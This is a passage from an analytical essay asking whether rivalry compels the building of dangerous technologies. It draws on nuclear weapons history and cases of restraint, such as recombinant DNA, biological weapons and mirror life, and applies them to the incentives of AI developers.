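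Rotblat's explanation is first-hand, but he gave it forty years later and based it on the colleagues he happened to talk to. He also leaves out the simpler possibility that many of his colleagues didn't know what he knew. A commenter on Belfield's essay says that the other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information. But at the project's Chicago laboratory, Franck and colleagues wrote that they had lived "in constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe. Secrecy helped sustain that fear. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos confronted Rotblat's superior with a file accusing Rotblat of spying, conceded that the file was worthless, and still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving.

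Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed any remaining doubt about whether it could build a bomb first, but work on the American bomb didn't slow down. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed up the project than between the surrender and the bomb's use.

The project's leaders may have had another rival in mind. According to Rotblat, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. If Groves meant it, competition was still part of the motive, but not the competition that had persuaded the scientists to join. The Soviet Union had no bomb and was years from having one. The war with Japan was a more urgent reason to finish, and Japan was not building a bomb either.

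The last months of the Manhattan Project support only half of the strong claim. Ethical concern hardly affected the work, as the claim predicts, but the race that had justified it was over. The work continued because of momentum, curiosity and the ongoing war.

### The scientists who objected

The Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, concluded on 1 June 1945 that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Ten days later, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government their reply.

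Franck and colleagues argued against a surprise nuclear attack under two opposite assumptions. If countries could agree to control nuclear weapons, a surprise attack would destroy the trust that an agreement needed. It would be better to show the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. If countries could not agree, an arms race was coming, and America should delay its start to build up a larger lead. Other countries would enter the race "only reluctantly" while they were guessing whether such a weapon worked, and using it would show them that it did.

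The second argument is that the leader should hold back even if rivals will build, because its success speeds up everyone else. Amodei concedes that this happens in AI. The scientists also judged the pace of the race well. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

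Franck took the report to Washington, and on 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its decision. Its scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, had told it that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Project officials later inked out parts of the report, as the historian Alex Wellerstein describes in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012). One of the inked-out sentences followed the passage in which the scientists explained that they had worked so fast because they feared Germany.

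On 17 July, the day after the first nuclear test, Szilard tried again with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). He and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender, and to make the decision himself. *False Dissenters* (2001), published in American Diplomacy, argues that neither the petition nor the Franck Report opposed every use of the bomb on Japan, and that Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, started the belief that they did.

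Truman never saw the petition. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves held it until August, and an assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it as secret. Belfield blames James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, but the museum traces the petition from hand to hand. This episode is therefore poor evidence that leaders under pressure ignore ethical arguments, because the official who disliked the argument kept it from the president.

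### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is a better test because the government's own chief advisers objected to it, they did so before the work sped up, and the country had a real rival.

A hydrogen bomb, or "Super", uses an ordinary atomic bomb to fuse hydrogen, which produces a much larger explosion. Adding fuel makes the explosion bigger, and the only limit is what a plane or ship can carry. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and several allies in science and politics pressed for the United States to build a hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. They argued that the Soviets would certainly succeed in time, so holding back would at best make the United States a second-class power.

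The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, put the question to its scientific advisers. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October, and all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the Super. Six of them wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but tied American restraint to inviting other countries to make the same pledge.

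The advisers wanted the United States to stay ahead in the arms race without building the Super, and they did not rely only on Soviet restraint. They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets used a Super, the United States could respond with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi thought that the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke its pledge. All eight advisers also recommended making more atomic bombs and designing them for use on the battlefield.

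Nor did they hide behind technical doubts. They gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden. He had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should refrain. At his security clearance hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer said Seaborg had not given his views before the meeting. He had to withdraw this when the government's lawyer produced the letter, as Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* shows. The advisers' opposition was strong but slightly less complete than Oppenheimer had made it sound.

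In its report, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission left the decision on the hydrogen bomb to the president. On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered work on it to go ahead. According to a later account by R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

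The strong claim rarely gets better support than this. The most respected scientists in the field objected on ethical grounds, the commission's chairman and most of its members agreed with them, and the possibility of a Soviet weapon outweighed them all. The objectors then mostly went back to work. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Hans Bethe went on taking part in the programme, Belfield notes, and the only person Daniel Ellsberg could name who had left over it was his own father, an engineer who designed factories. (Ellsberg was an analyst of nuclear war plans who later became a critic of them.)

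Even so, rivalry doesn't fully explain how the objections faded. Calculations suggested that the early designs for the Super would work badly. In 1951, Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found an arrangement in which a small atomic explosion could set off a fusion explosion of any size, and Oppenheimer stopped resisting. He explained why at the 1954 hearing: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it" (Oppenheimer, 1954, *In the matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). He said that people argue about what to do with it only after it works, and that it had been the same with the atomic bomb.

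On this account, an elegant solution overcame Oppenheimer's objection, though the danger he had warned of in 1949 was no smaller in 1951. But he was speaking to a board that could end his career in government, and did, partly because of his opposition to the Super. He had good reason to present himself as someone who helped once the idea looked sound.

### Could the United States have waited?

Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, returned to the decision in 1975, soon after the government declassified the committee's advice. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he asked what would have happened if Truman had taken that advice and the Soviets had gone ahead anyway.

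The United States exploded its first full hydrogen device, named Mike, in November 1952. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. The Soviet test of August 1953 also used fusion, but its design was more limited and its yield was only a few hundred kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). The Soviets first tested a weapon comparable to the American ones in November 1955.

York assumed that the August 1953 test would have prompted a crash programme if the United States did not already have one. Better computers and several more years of research on fusion would have helped the Americans, so he expected them to need no more time than they really took after 1950, and perhaps less. He compared the actual history with two others:

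| | First full American test | First full Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| **York's most probable alternative** | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| **York's worst plausible alternative** | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the two countries would have tested the weapon within a few months of each other. York thought this gap would have mattered little, because turning a first test into a large stock of weapons usually takes several years. Meanwhile, the United States would have had its many atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton design, tested in November 1952, that was probably more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953.

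He thought the Soviets would have taken longer than this if America had held back, because they had learned from the Mike test that a much better design existed. The test's fallout might also have given them clues about how the design worked. He suggested that, at best, the delay might have lasted until both countries had leaders more interested in arms control, but he put the chance of avoiding the weapon altogether at much less than even.

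Evidence from the Soviet side weakens the more hopeful parts of York's argument. By his own account, both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950, so the Soviets weren't merely following Truman. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness and carried on either way. The historian David Holloway later found that Soviet scientists got nothing useful from the fallout of the Mike test, though they knew it had succeeded, which may have spurred them on. York's extra two or three years therefore look less likely than he thought.

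His main conclusion still holds, though, because his worst case already assumes that the Soviets show no restraint and lose no time. Truman's claim that there was no choice is right only if testing the weapon three years later would have put the United States in serious danger. York gives good reasons to think it wouldn't have. He was writing with hindsight, but the advisers had made the central point, about retaliation with atomic bombs, in 1949.

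A rival's determination can therefore make a weapon very likely to exist eventually without forcing anyone to build it first. The United States probably had a choice about when nuclear weapons would arrive, but little choice about whether they would.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the United States raced to close a missile gap with the Soviet Union that did not exist. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that can carry a warhead from one continent to another, in August 1957. The United States did not do so until November 1958. Between the two tests, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and an expert panel warned the US government in the Gaither Report that the country was falling behind.

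Ellsberg joined RAND, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, in this period. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), which Belfield quotes, he describes secret estimates from 1958 that the Soviets might have several hundred of the missiles as early as 1959 and thousands in the 1960s. With so many, they could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg believed the estimates. He worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer, and he declined to join RAND's generous pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect.

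In 1961, a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four. The United States had about forty.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was producing missiles "like sausages". For Ellsberg, the most important discovery was that the Soviets could have built far more missiles since their first test but had decided not to. He had assumed that they were bent on world conquest, as Hitler had been, and would take any chance to get ahead. The United States had built its own missiles as if the Soviets had done so.

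Belfield estimates that the American programme brought these missiles forward by about five years. He notes that the United States did not slow down when it learned the truth. An earlier scare about Soviet bombers had followed a similar course. In the mid-1950s, American intelligence estimated hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviets had 30 of their new M-4 bombers in 1956 and produced only 93 in total.

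Secrecy and self-interest helped such errors last. The US Army and Navy doubted the missile gap, but officials sidelined their dissent, and the estimate that disproved it was classified above Top Secret.

Commenters on Belfield's essay objected that he had picked cases that fitted his warning and judged them with hindsight. Countries have also underestimated their rivals. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 astonished most American officials, although York notes that most atomic scientists had predicted its timing almost exactly. Belfield replied that he had not meant to show which error is more common, and a related article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) grants that not every rush to build a new weapon is mistaken. This limits what the cases can prove, but they still weaken the strong claim. People feel as much pressure from an imaginary rival as from a real one, so builders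 who sincerely say they have no choice may be making a mistake that better information would correct.

### The comparison with AI

Some AI researchers have explained their own conduct by paraphrasing Oppenheimer, in remarks that do not mention a rival. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, told The New York Times in 2023 that when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about what is technically sweet. Altman also paraphrased Oppenheimer in the same newspaper that year, saying that technology happens because it is possible.

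In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against the idea in 2025, partly because they expected rivals to respond. Belfield wrote his essay for people in AI safety, who he feared might one day support a crash programme of this kind against a rival that was not racing. He estimated that an effort on the Manhattan Project's scale would cost about $84 billion a year. Before they back one, he wants them to look for evidence that the rival is racing, such as leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing or large amounts of computing power in use.

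The comparison with AI fails in several places. The bomb had a single customer, and Truman could have stopped the American hydrogen bomb with one decision. Several companies build frontier AI with money from investors and customers, and no chief executive can call off the others' work. AI staff, however, have more influence over their employers than Rotblat had. A physicist who left Los Alamos had no competing laboratory to join, while an AI researcher who objects to one company's conduct can take valuable skills to another, although moving to a competitor may not slow the technology at all.

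AI companies also sell what they make. Rivals can test a released model within hours, so a company is unlikely to do what the Americans did and spend years racing a competitor that has no programme. It can more easily misjudge a competitor's unreleased systems, or whether the competitor would slow down if others did. Giving up the hydrogen bomb would not have meant losing medicines or revenue, since, as the General Advisory Committee noted, it had no known use outside war.

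A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which took enormous factories to produce in the 1940s. Franck and colleagues suggested rationing uranium ore as perhaps the simplest method of international control. By contrast, anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it at almost no cost. Training a frontier model still takes large numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can track to some extent, but it produces nothing like the fallout that can reveal a nuclear test to a distant country.

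## Has a powerful technology ever been left unbuilt on ethical grounds?

Ethical objections rarely slowed the nuclear programmes, but people in other fields have held back from technologies they could have built or used. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people passed up a technology because of harm to others, even though they could have expected to gain a lot from it. These criteria exclude giving up something worthless, which takes no restraint, and dropping a product because lawsuits would ruin the company, which is self-protection.

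The table compares six cases by what there was to gain, who decided, whether they could check on rivals, and how long the restraint lasted.

| | What there was to gain | Who decided | Could they check on rivals? | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974** | Scientific credit, with profits still distant | Leading biologists | Mostly, in a small field | Seven months, then work resumed under rules |
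| **Human cloning, since 1997** | Little | Scientists and governments | Partly | Still holds, as far as anyone knows |
| **Heritable gene editing** | Little yet, perhaps much later | Scientists and governments | Partly | One scientist broke it in 2018 |
| **US biological weapons, 1969** | Little for a nuclear power | The president | No | Still holds in the US, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| **South Africa's atomic bombs, 1989** | Little once the threat had faded | The president | It had no nuclear rival nearby | Still holds |
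| **Mirror life, 2024** | Knowledge and speculative industrial uses | Leading biologists | Partly | Two years, but nobody can build it yet |

### Seven months without certain experiments

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Biologists learned to put it into bacteria in the early 1970s, and some of them worried that they might create a germ that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already put off his own experiment with a virus that causes tumours in rodents. In July 1974, he and ten others published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to defer the most worrying kinds of experiment until scientists could discuss them at an international meeting.

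About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous. They continued to rule out a few experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety built up.

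Scientists everywhere appear to have observed the moratorium, and they gave up very little by doing so. Few laboratories could do the experiments, so a scientist who waited could be fairly sure that competitors were waiting too. Genentech, the first company to build its business on the technique, opened only in 1976.

James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon turned against its caution. He complained that colleagues were putting off research because of dangers nobody could measure, as Zadeh recounts in *The Doomsday Organism*, a 2026 article about a later biological scare. The accidents that biologists feared never happened, so Watson was probably right about the size of the danger, though nobody could have been sure of that in 1974. The pause slightly delayed early genetic engineering and made it more careful, but it did not stop the work, and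 most of the scientists never intended it to.

### Human cloning and gene-edited babies

In February 1997, Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned cloning human beings. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys two decades after Dolly, so the technical barrier is probably lower than it was, but nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby.

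People have long refrained from cloning humans, but few want to do it. Most cloned animal embryos die before birth, and people who want a child usually have better options.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's genes in ways its descendants would inherit, would make countries more competitive, yet they barely pursue it, even without an explicit agreement. Her claim about competitiveness is a guess. Traits such as intelligence depend on thousands of genes with tiny effects, and an edited child takes about twenty years to grow up, so a government worried about its rivals would gain nothing soon. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering as a candidate case that the group has not investigated.

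In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. According to Zadeh, He Jiankui expected a Nobel Prize. Instead, scientists around the world condemned the experiment, his university dismissed him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and two of his colleagues to shorter terms. China later made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos.

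The breach shows how little the scientific community could check. He Jiankui had kept most of the work secret, and the world learned of it only shortly before he announced it. But the breach didn't start a race. A Russian biologist who announced similar plans in 2019 has not reported carrying them out. One person did go ahead, which fits the argument that someone else always will, but the technology did not then spread, because he went to prison instead of gaining an advantage.

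In 2025, American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing. If they find paying customers, restraint will be harder to maintain than it has been so far.

### A treaty that one side broke

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. He spoke of the danger to humanity, but he also had practical reasons. The weapons were unreliable in battle, the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Franck and his colleagues had made a similar point about using the atomic bomb.

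The Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty, banned the development and stockpiling of these weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. A defector revealed the scale of the programme to Britain in 1989, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

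AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* cites this programme as the best example of a government secretly doing something that most people consider unethical. American restraint did not win Soviet trust. Ken Alibek, a senior official at Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a cover story.

So the third premise of the race argument, that rivals will not wait, was true here, but the conclusion still failed. The United States stayed out for two decades while its main rival built the weapons, and it didn't restart its own programme when it found out. It could hold back because it had another way to deter an attack, as the General Advisory Committee had said of the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The case is good evidence that a country can hold back alone when it has a substitute, but weaker evidence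 about what a country would do if holding back left it defenceless.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country to have given up nuclear weapons that it built itself. Its white minority government secretly built six atomic bombs. F. W. de Klerk ordered an end to the programme after becoming president in September 1989, and technicians had taken the bombs apart by 1991. South Africa then joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and let international inspectors check its records and materials. De Klerk told the public about the bombs in 1993.

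De Klerk later said that the idea of destroying a city in a neighbouring country had appalled him, but he had several other reasons to give up the bombs. The government had wanted them as protection against Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa, and by 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. The programme also hindered better relations with the West. Some historians also suspect that the government did not want to hand nuclear weapons to the black majority that would soon be voting. Nobody can tell whether the ethical motive would have been enough on its own.

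The Manhattan Project sped up after Germany's defeat, whereas South Africa stopped its nuclear weapons program when its enemy withdrew, even though it had already paid for the bombs. A project with momentum can therefore be stopped when one person has the authority to stop it and good reasons to do so.

Most nuclear programmes ended earlier than South Africa's. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. This is surprising for a weapon that every state is supposed to need. But some of those states, such as South Korea and Taiwan, gave up under heavy pressure from the United States, which also helped to protect them.

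### The call against mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. Mirror life would reverse both. Biologists once hoped it would help them understand how life began. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes another hope, that it would support a separate industrial biology that ordinary germs could not infect.

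In 2019, the US National Science Foundation funded a team that included the biochemist Kate Adamala to work towards a mirror cell. Zadeh puts the grants at around $4 million, while Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* gives $3 million. Mirror molecules are useful because they resist being broken down, but Adamala and others gradually realised that the same resistance could make a mirror bacterium catastrophic. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals, plants and soil.

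In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in Adamala, Agashe and colleagues' *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) and a 299-page technical report that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be dangerous. Several of these scientists had themselves hoped to create such an organism.

Official bodies have mostly sided with them. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) lists an endorsement by Germany's biosafety commission in September 2025 and a joint call for international safeguards from a Chinese and an American organisation in February 2026. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium. None of these is legally binding, and Think Global Health published a warning that scientists' self-restraint would not be enough without lasting policy.

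Some biologists disagree. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas told Zadeh that mirror bacteria would struggle to find food and would face fierce competition from natural organisms. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the technical report, answers that mirror bacteria could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, such as glycerol. Ellington also fears losing discoveries that nobody can yet foresee.

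The disagreement already affects research. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has spent a decade trying to build a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that makes proteins in cells. It could speed up the search for new drugs, and Zhu has warned against hasty bans. John Glass, who signed the 2024 warning, says that a mirror ribosome would shorten the time needed to create mirror life. Zhu wrote in 2025 that his laboratory was still years away.

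*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) confirms that mirror life does not exist. RAND, the think tank that published the guide, says scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years. Nobody could have broken the moratorium yet, so its first two years are little evidence of whether it will last. But the moratorium does show that researchers can give up one of their own goals when their analysis gives them reason to.

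They gave up little money, however. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria, which by most accounts lack substantial benefits, with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage. Most of the commercial promise is in mirror molecules used as drugs or materials, which The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* recommends continuing to allow.

Mirror life is also a poor fit for AI Impacts' description of a resisted temptation, because it would harm its makers too. This makes restraint easier to recommend even when a rival may be cheating, since building a second mirror bacterium would not protect anyone from the first. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the United States to commit clearly to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying to.

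### Do the lists contain only the easy cases?

Grace, AI Impacts and Maas all searched for examples of restraint, so their lists cannot show how often restraint succeeds. A fair estimate would need a list of dangerous and tempting technologies chosen without knowing what happened to them, and no such list appears to exist. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases but says many need much more analysis.

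Some of his examples have explanations other than ethical concern. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers' preference for petrol cars, which they thought more masculine and better for touring. The batteries of the time were also poor. He also says governments often dropped a weapon because they thought it would not work or would cost too much, and acted on real concern about risks, treaties, their reputation or public opinion only "in a few cases".

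But Maas also points to a bias in the other direction. People remember the weapons that countries built better than the ones they rejected. Edward Teller, for example, proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and it was never built. People who later learn of such a plan tend to assume that it could never have worked, so they don't count its rejection as restraint.

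One well-chosen counterexample would refute the strong claim. But estimating how likely AI developers are to hold back requires knowing how common restraint is, and the lists can't show that.

The other suspicion is that people resist only technologies that are worth little. Grace half concedes this for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which she says may just not be useful. AI Impacts tried to meet the objection by studying three valuable technologies:

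- Geoengineering, in this case cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has prevented most of the research.
- Nuclear power could have saved some countries tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year, but they banned it or regulated it heavily.
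- Human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Drug companies did not run one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

These large sums measure the benefit to society, not the developer's profit. A drug company that finished a month earlier might have sold no more doses, and no single firm would collect the savings from a cooler planet. AI Impacts says it can't tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance. The doubt is serious because developers compete for what they can keep for themselves.

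These cases were also not mainly races. Italy lost money by giving up nuclear power, but France did not gain a permanent lead over it by keeping its reactors. The people who said no were often regulators, who take the blame if something they approve goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well. No regulator has the power to withhold approval from most frontier AI developers.

### Which of the conditions AI shares

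Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* (2026) gives five reasons why the mirror-life moratorium has held. Researchers in the field agreed that the harm could not be contained, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, the research community was small, no state had staked its position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. The column argues that all five were necessary for restraint and that AI has none of them.

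The other cases suggest that these conditions are too demanding. The biologists of 1974 paused without agreeing that the harm would be uncontainable, and Nixon gave up biological weapons in the middle of the Cold War. The column also overstates the agreement about mirror life, since Ellington and Zhu dissent. AI partly meets some of the conditions, since only a few companies work at the frontier and some of the field's pioneers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have called for caution.

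More consistently, the people who decided gave up little by holding back, because they had a substitute, expected no large profit, or faced no rival who could gain much from their absence. When American leaders believed that a rival's success would endanger the country, as with the hydrogen bomb, they went ahead.

Maas adds that governments found it easier to stop when a technology needed long development, with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way. It also helped if one institution controlled the work or if the public disliked it. He finds these features weak or missing in AI. A frontier developer can sell each model while it works on the next, whereas the builders of a mirror cell might go decades without income. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in early 2023 was about 2,500 times Zadeh's figure for the mirror-life grants. AI Impacts also expects companies to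 keep more of the value that AI creates than anyone could have kept from geoengineering or nuclear power.

Lessons from nuclear power would apply better to AI if powerful systems need large facilities that outsiders can track, as frontier training does today. But AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Partial success in limiting AI may also be worth less, because a single system might be enough to endanger everyone, whereas halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the waste.

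The reward developers see in a technology depends partly on how dangerous they believe it is. Grace points out that an AI system that would probably destroy its makers is worth nothing to them, so they have no economic incentive to build it. Mirror life lost most of its appeal for this reason once its pioneers accepted the danger. Many AI developers think they can control their systems, so they still see a reward in building them. Kalra and colleagues expect the same belief to be one reason somebody might still try to create mirror life.

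Even if everyone agreed that powerful AI was dangerous, developers might still be tempted to build it. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms that understand the danger may still race for the prize. A mirror bacterium offers its maker no comparable prize, whereas a company that builds a highly capable AI system and avoids disaster could earn more than anyone in these six cases gave up.

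## How much is due to curiosity, career and conviction rather than rivals?

A developer can find building powerful AI rewarding even if nobody else is building it. Researchers worked on neural networks, the method behind today's AI, for decades when the subject was unfashionable and brought in little money. Some AI research would therefore continue without competitors. It is harder to say whether it would continue at the same speed and with the same risks, because curiosity, ambition, money and a belief that AI will do good can lead people to act just as they would from fear of a rival.

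### The pull of discovery

In *The Doomsday Invention*, a 2015 article in The New Yorker, Raffi Khatchadourian described a conversation between Geoffrey Hinton and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

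Hinton's answer echoes Oppenheimer's phrase "technically sweet". But he also said he didn't expect AI to match people before 2070, and research is easier to enjoy when its dangers seem half a century away.

Hinton left Google in 2023, aged 75, to speak freely about the risks of AI. He told The New York Times that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, and that part of him regretted his life's work, though he consoled himself that somebody else would have done it. He also told the newspaper that Google had been careful about what it released until Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine and threatened Google's main business. Hinton therefore attributed his own research to curiosity and Google's hurry to competition. He may be right about both, because choosing to study a technology is a separate decision from rushing to release it.

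The desire for scientific credit is harder to separate from rivalry. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957) that scientists fight over who was first because science rewards originality with recognition, which is nearly all that discoverers can keep once their results are public. He didn't think vanity could explain the fights, since modest people joined in and bystanders with nothing to gain took sides. Charles Darwin disliked the idea of writing to establish priority, but admitted he would be vexed if someone published his ideas first.

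In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured how this kind of competition affects the quality of research. They studied biologists who work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, which records objective measures of each result's quality. The most promising proteins attracted the most competitors, and teams finished their work on these proteins sooner but did it less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

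This is some of the best evidence from any field for the weak claim, because it compares people who do similar work but have different amounts to gain from winning. It also shows that rivalry is only part of the explanation, since the scientists with less reason to race still worked out the protein structures, and took more care.

If credit were the main motive at AI companies, they would publish their methods. In 2023, OpenAI withheld the size and training details of its GPT-4 model, citing competition as well as safety. Such secrecy suggests that commercial rivalry often outweighs the wish for scientific credit. The companies still advertise their discoveries. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that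 had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years. The company gains prestige this way without revealing to competitors how to build the model.

### Building because it seems right

Amodei's father died of hepatitis C in 2006, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), which summarises a profile in The Wall Street Journal. Drugs that cure most patients arrived less than ten years later. Amodei has cited his father's death in interviews to explain why he takes the benefits of faster progress seriously. For someone who thinks this way, people also die because of delay, so ethical concern is a reason to hurry.

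A rough calculation shows how strongly the prospect of saving lives supports building advanced AI quickly. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lose 30 million lives. Since about 8 billion people are alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points, even if we ignore future generations.

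Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore accept a year's delay if it would lower that risk to 9.6%. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could substantially reduce the danger, according to Business Standard. Belief in AI's benefits therefore doesn't explain why a developer with his stated views would keep up the pace. He says competition is part of the reason.

The belief that one's own company is safer than its rivals can itself be a reason to compete. Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about three months before writing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, argues that this happened there. If staff think Anthropic will do more good than its competitors, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to work on AI capabilities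 at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement.

The belief may not have caused every step, because other things also changed over those years, including the evidence about what AI could do. But Zarkesh also points out that the belief could sustain itself, because Anthropic's staff have an incentive to think badly of competitors. The better they think of them, the harder it is to defend Anthropic's own speed. He says he noticed this bias in himself only after he left and talked to people at other companies.

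One way to check how much rivalry matters is to see how a company responds when a rival shows good faith. In autumn 2026, OpenAI published figures on how well its successive models predict text, information that developers normally guard closely. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, though he accepts that OpenAI may have preferred a measure that suited it. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported his complaint that Amodei gave the disclosure one sentence in an essay, in *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (roughly, "Former Anthropic researcher: Amodei and Altman should sit down and talk"). One sentence is weak evidence of distrust. Anthropic's response to a gesture that required OpenAI to give up more would be better evidence.

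### What researchers say in surveys

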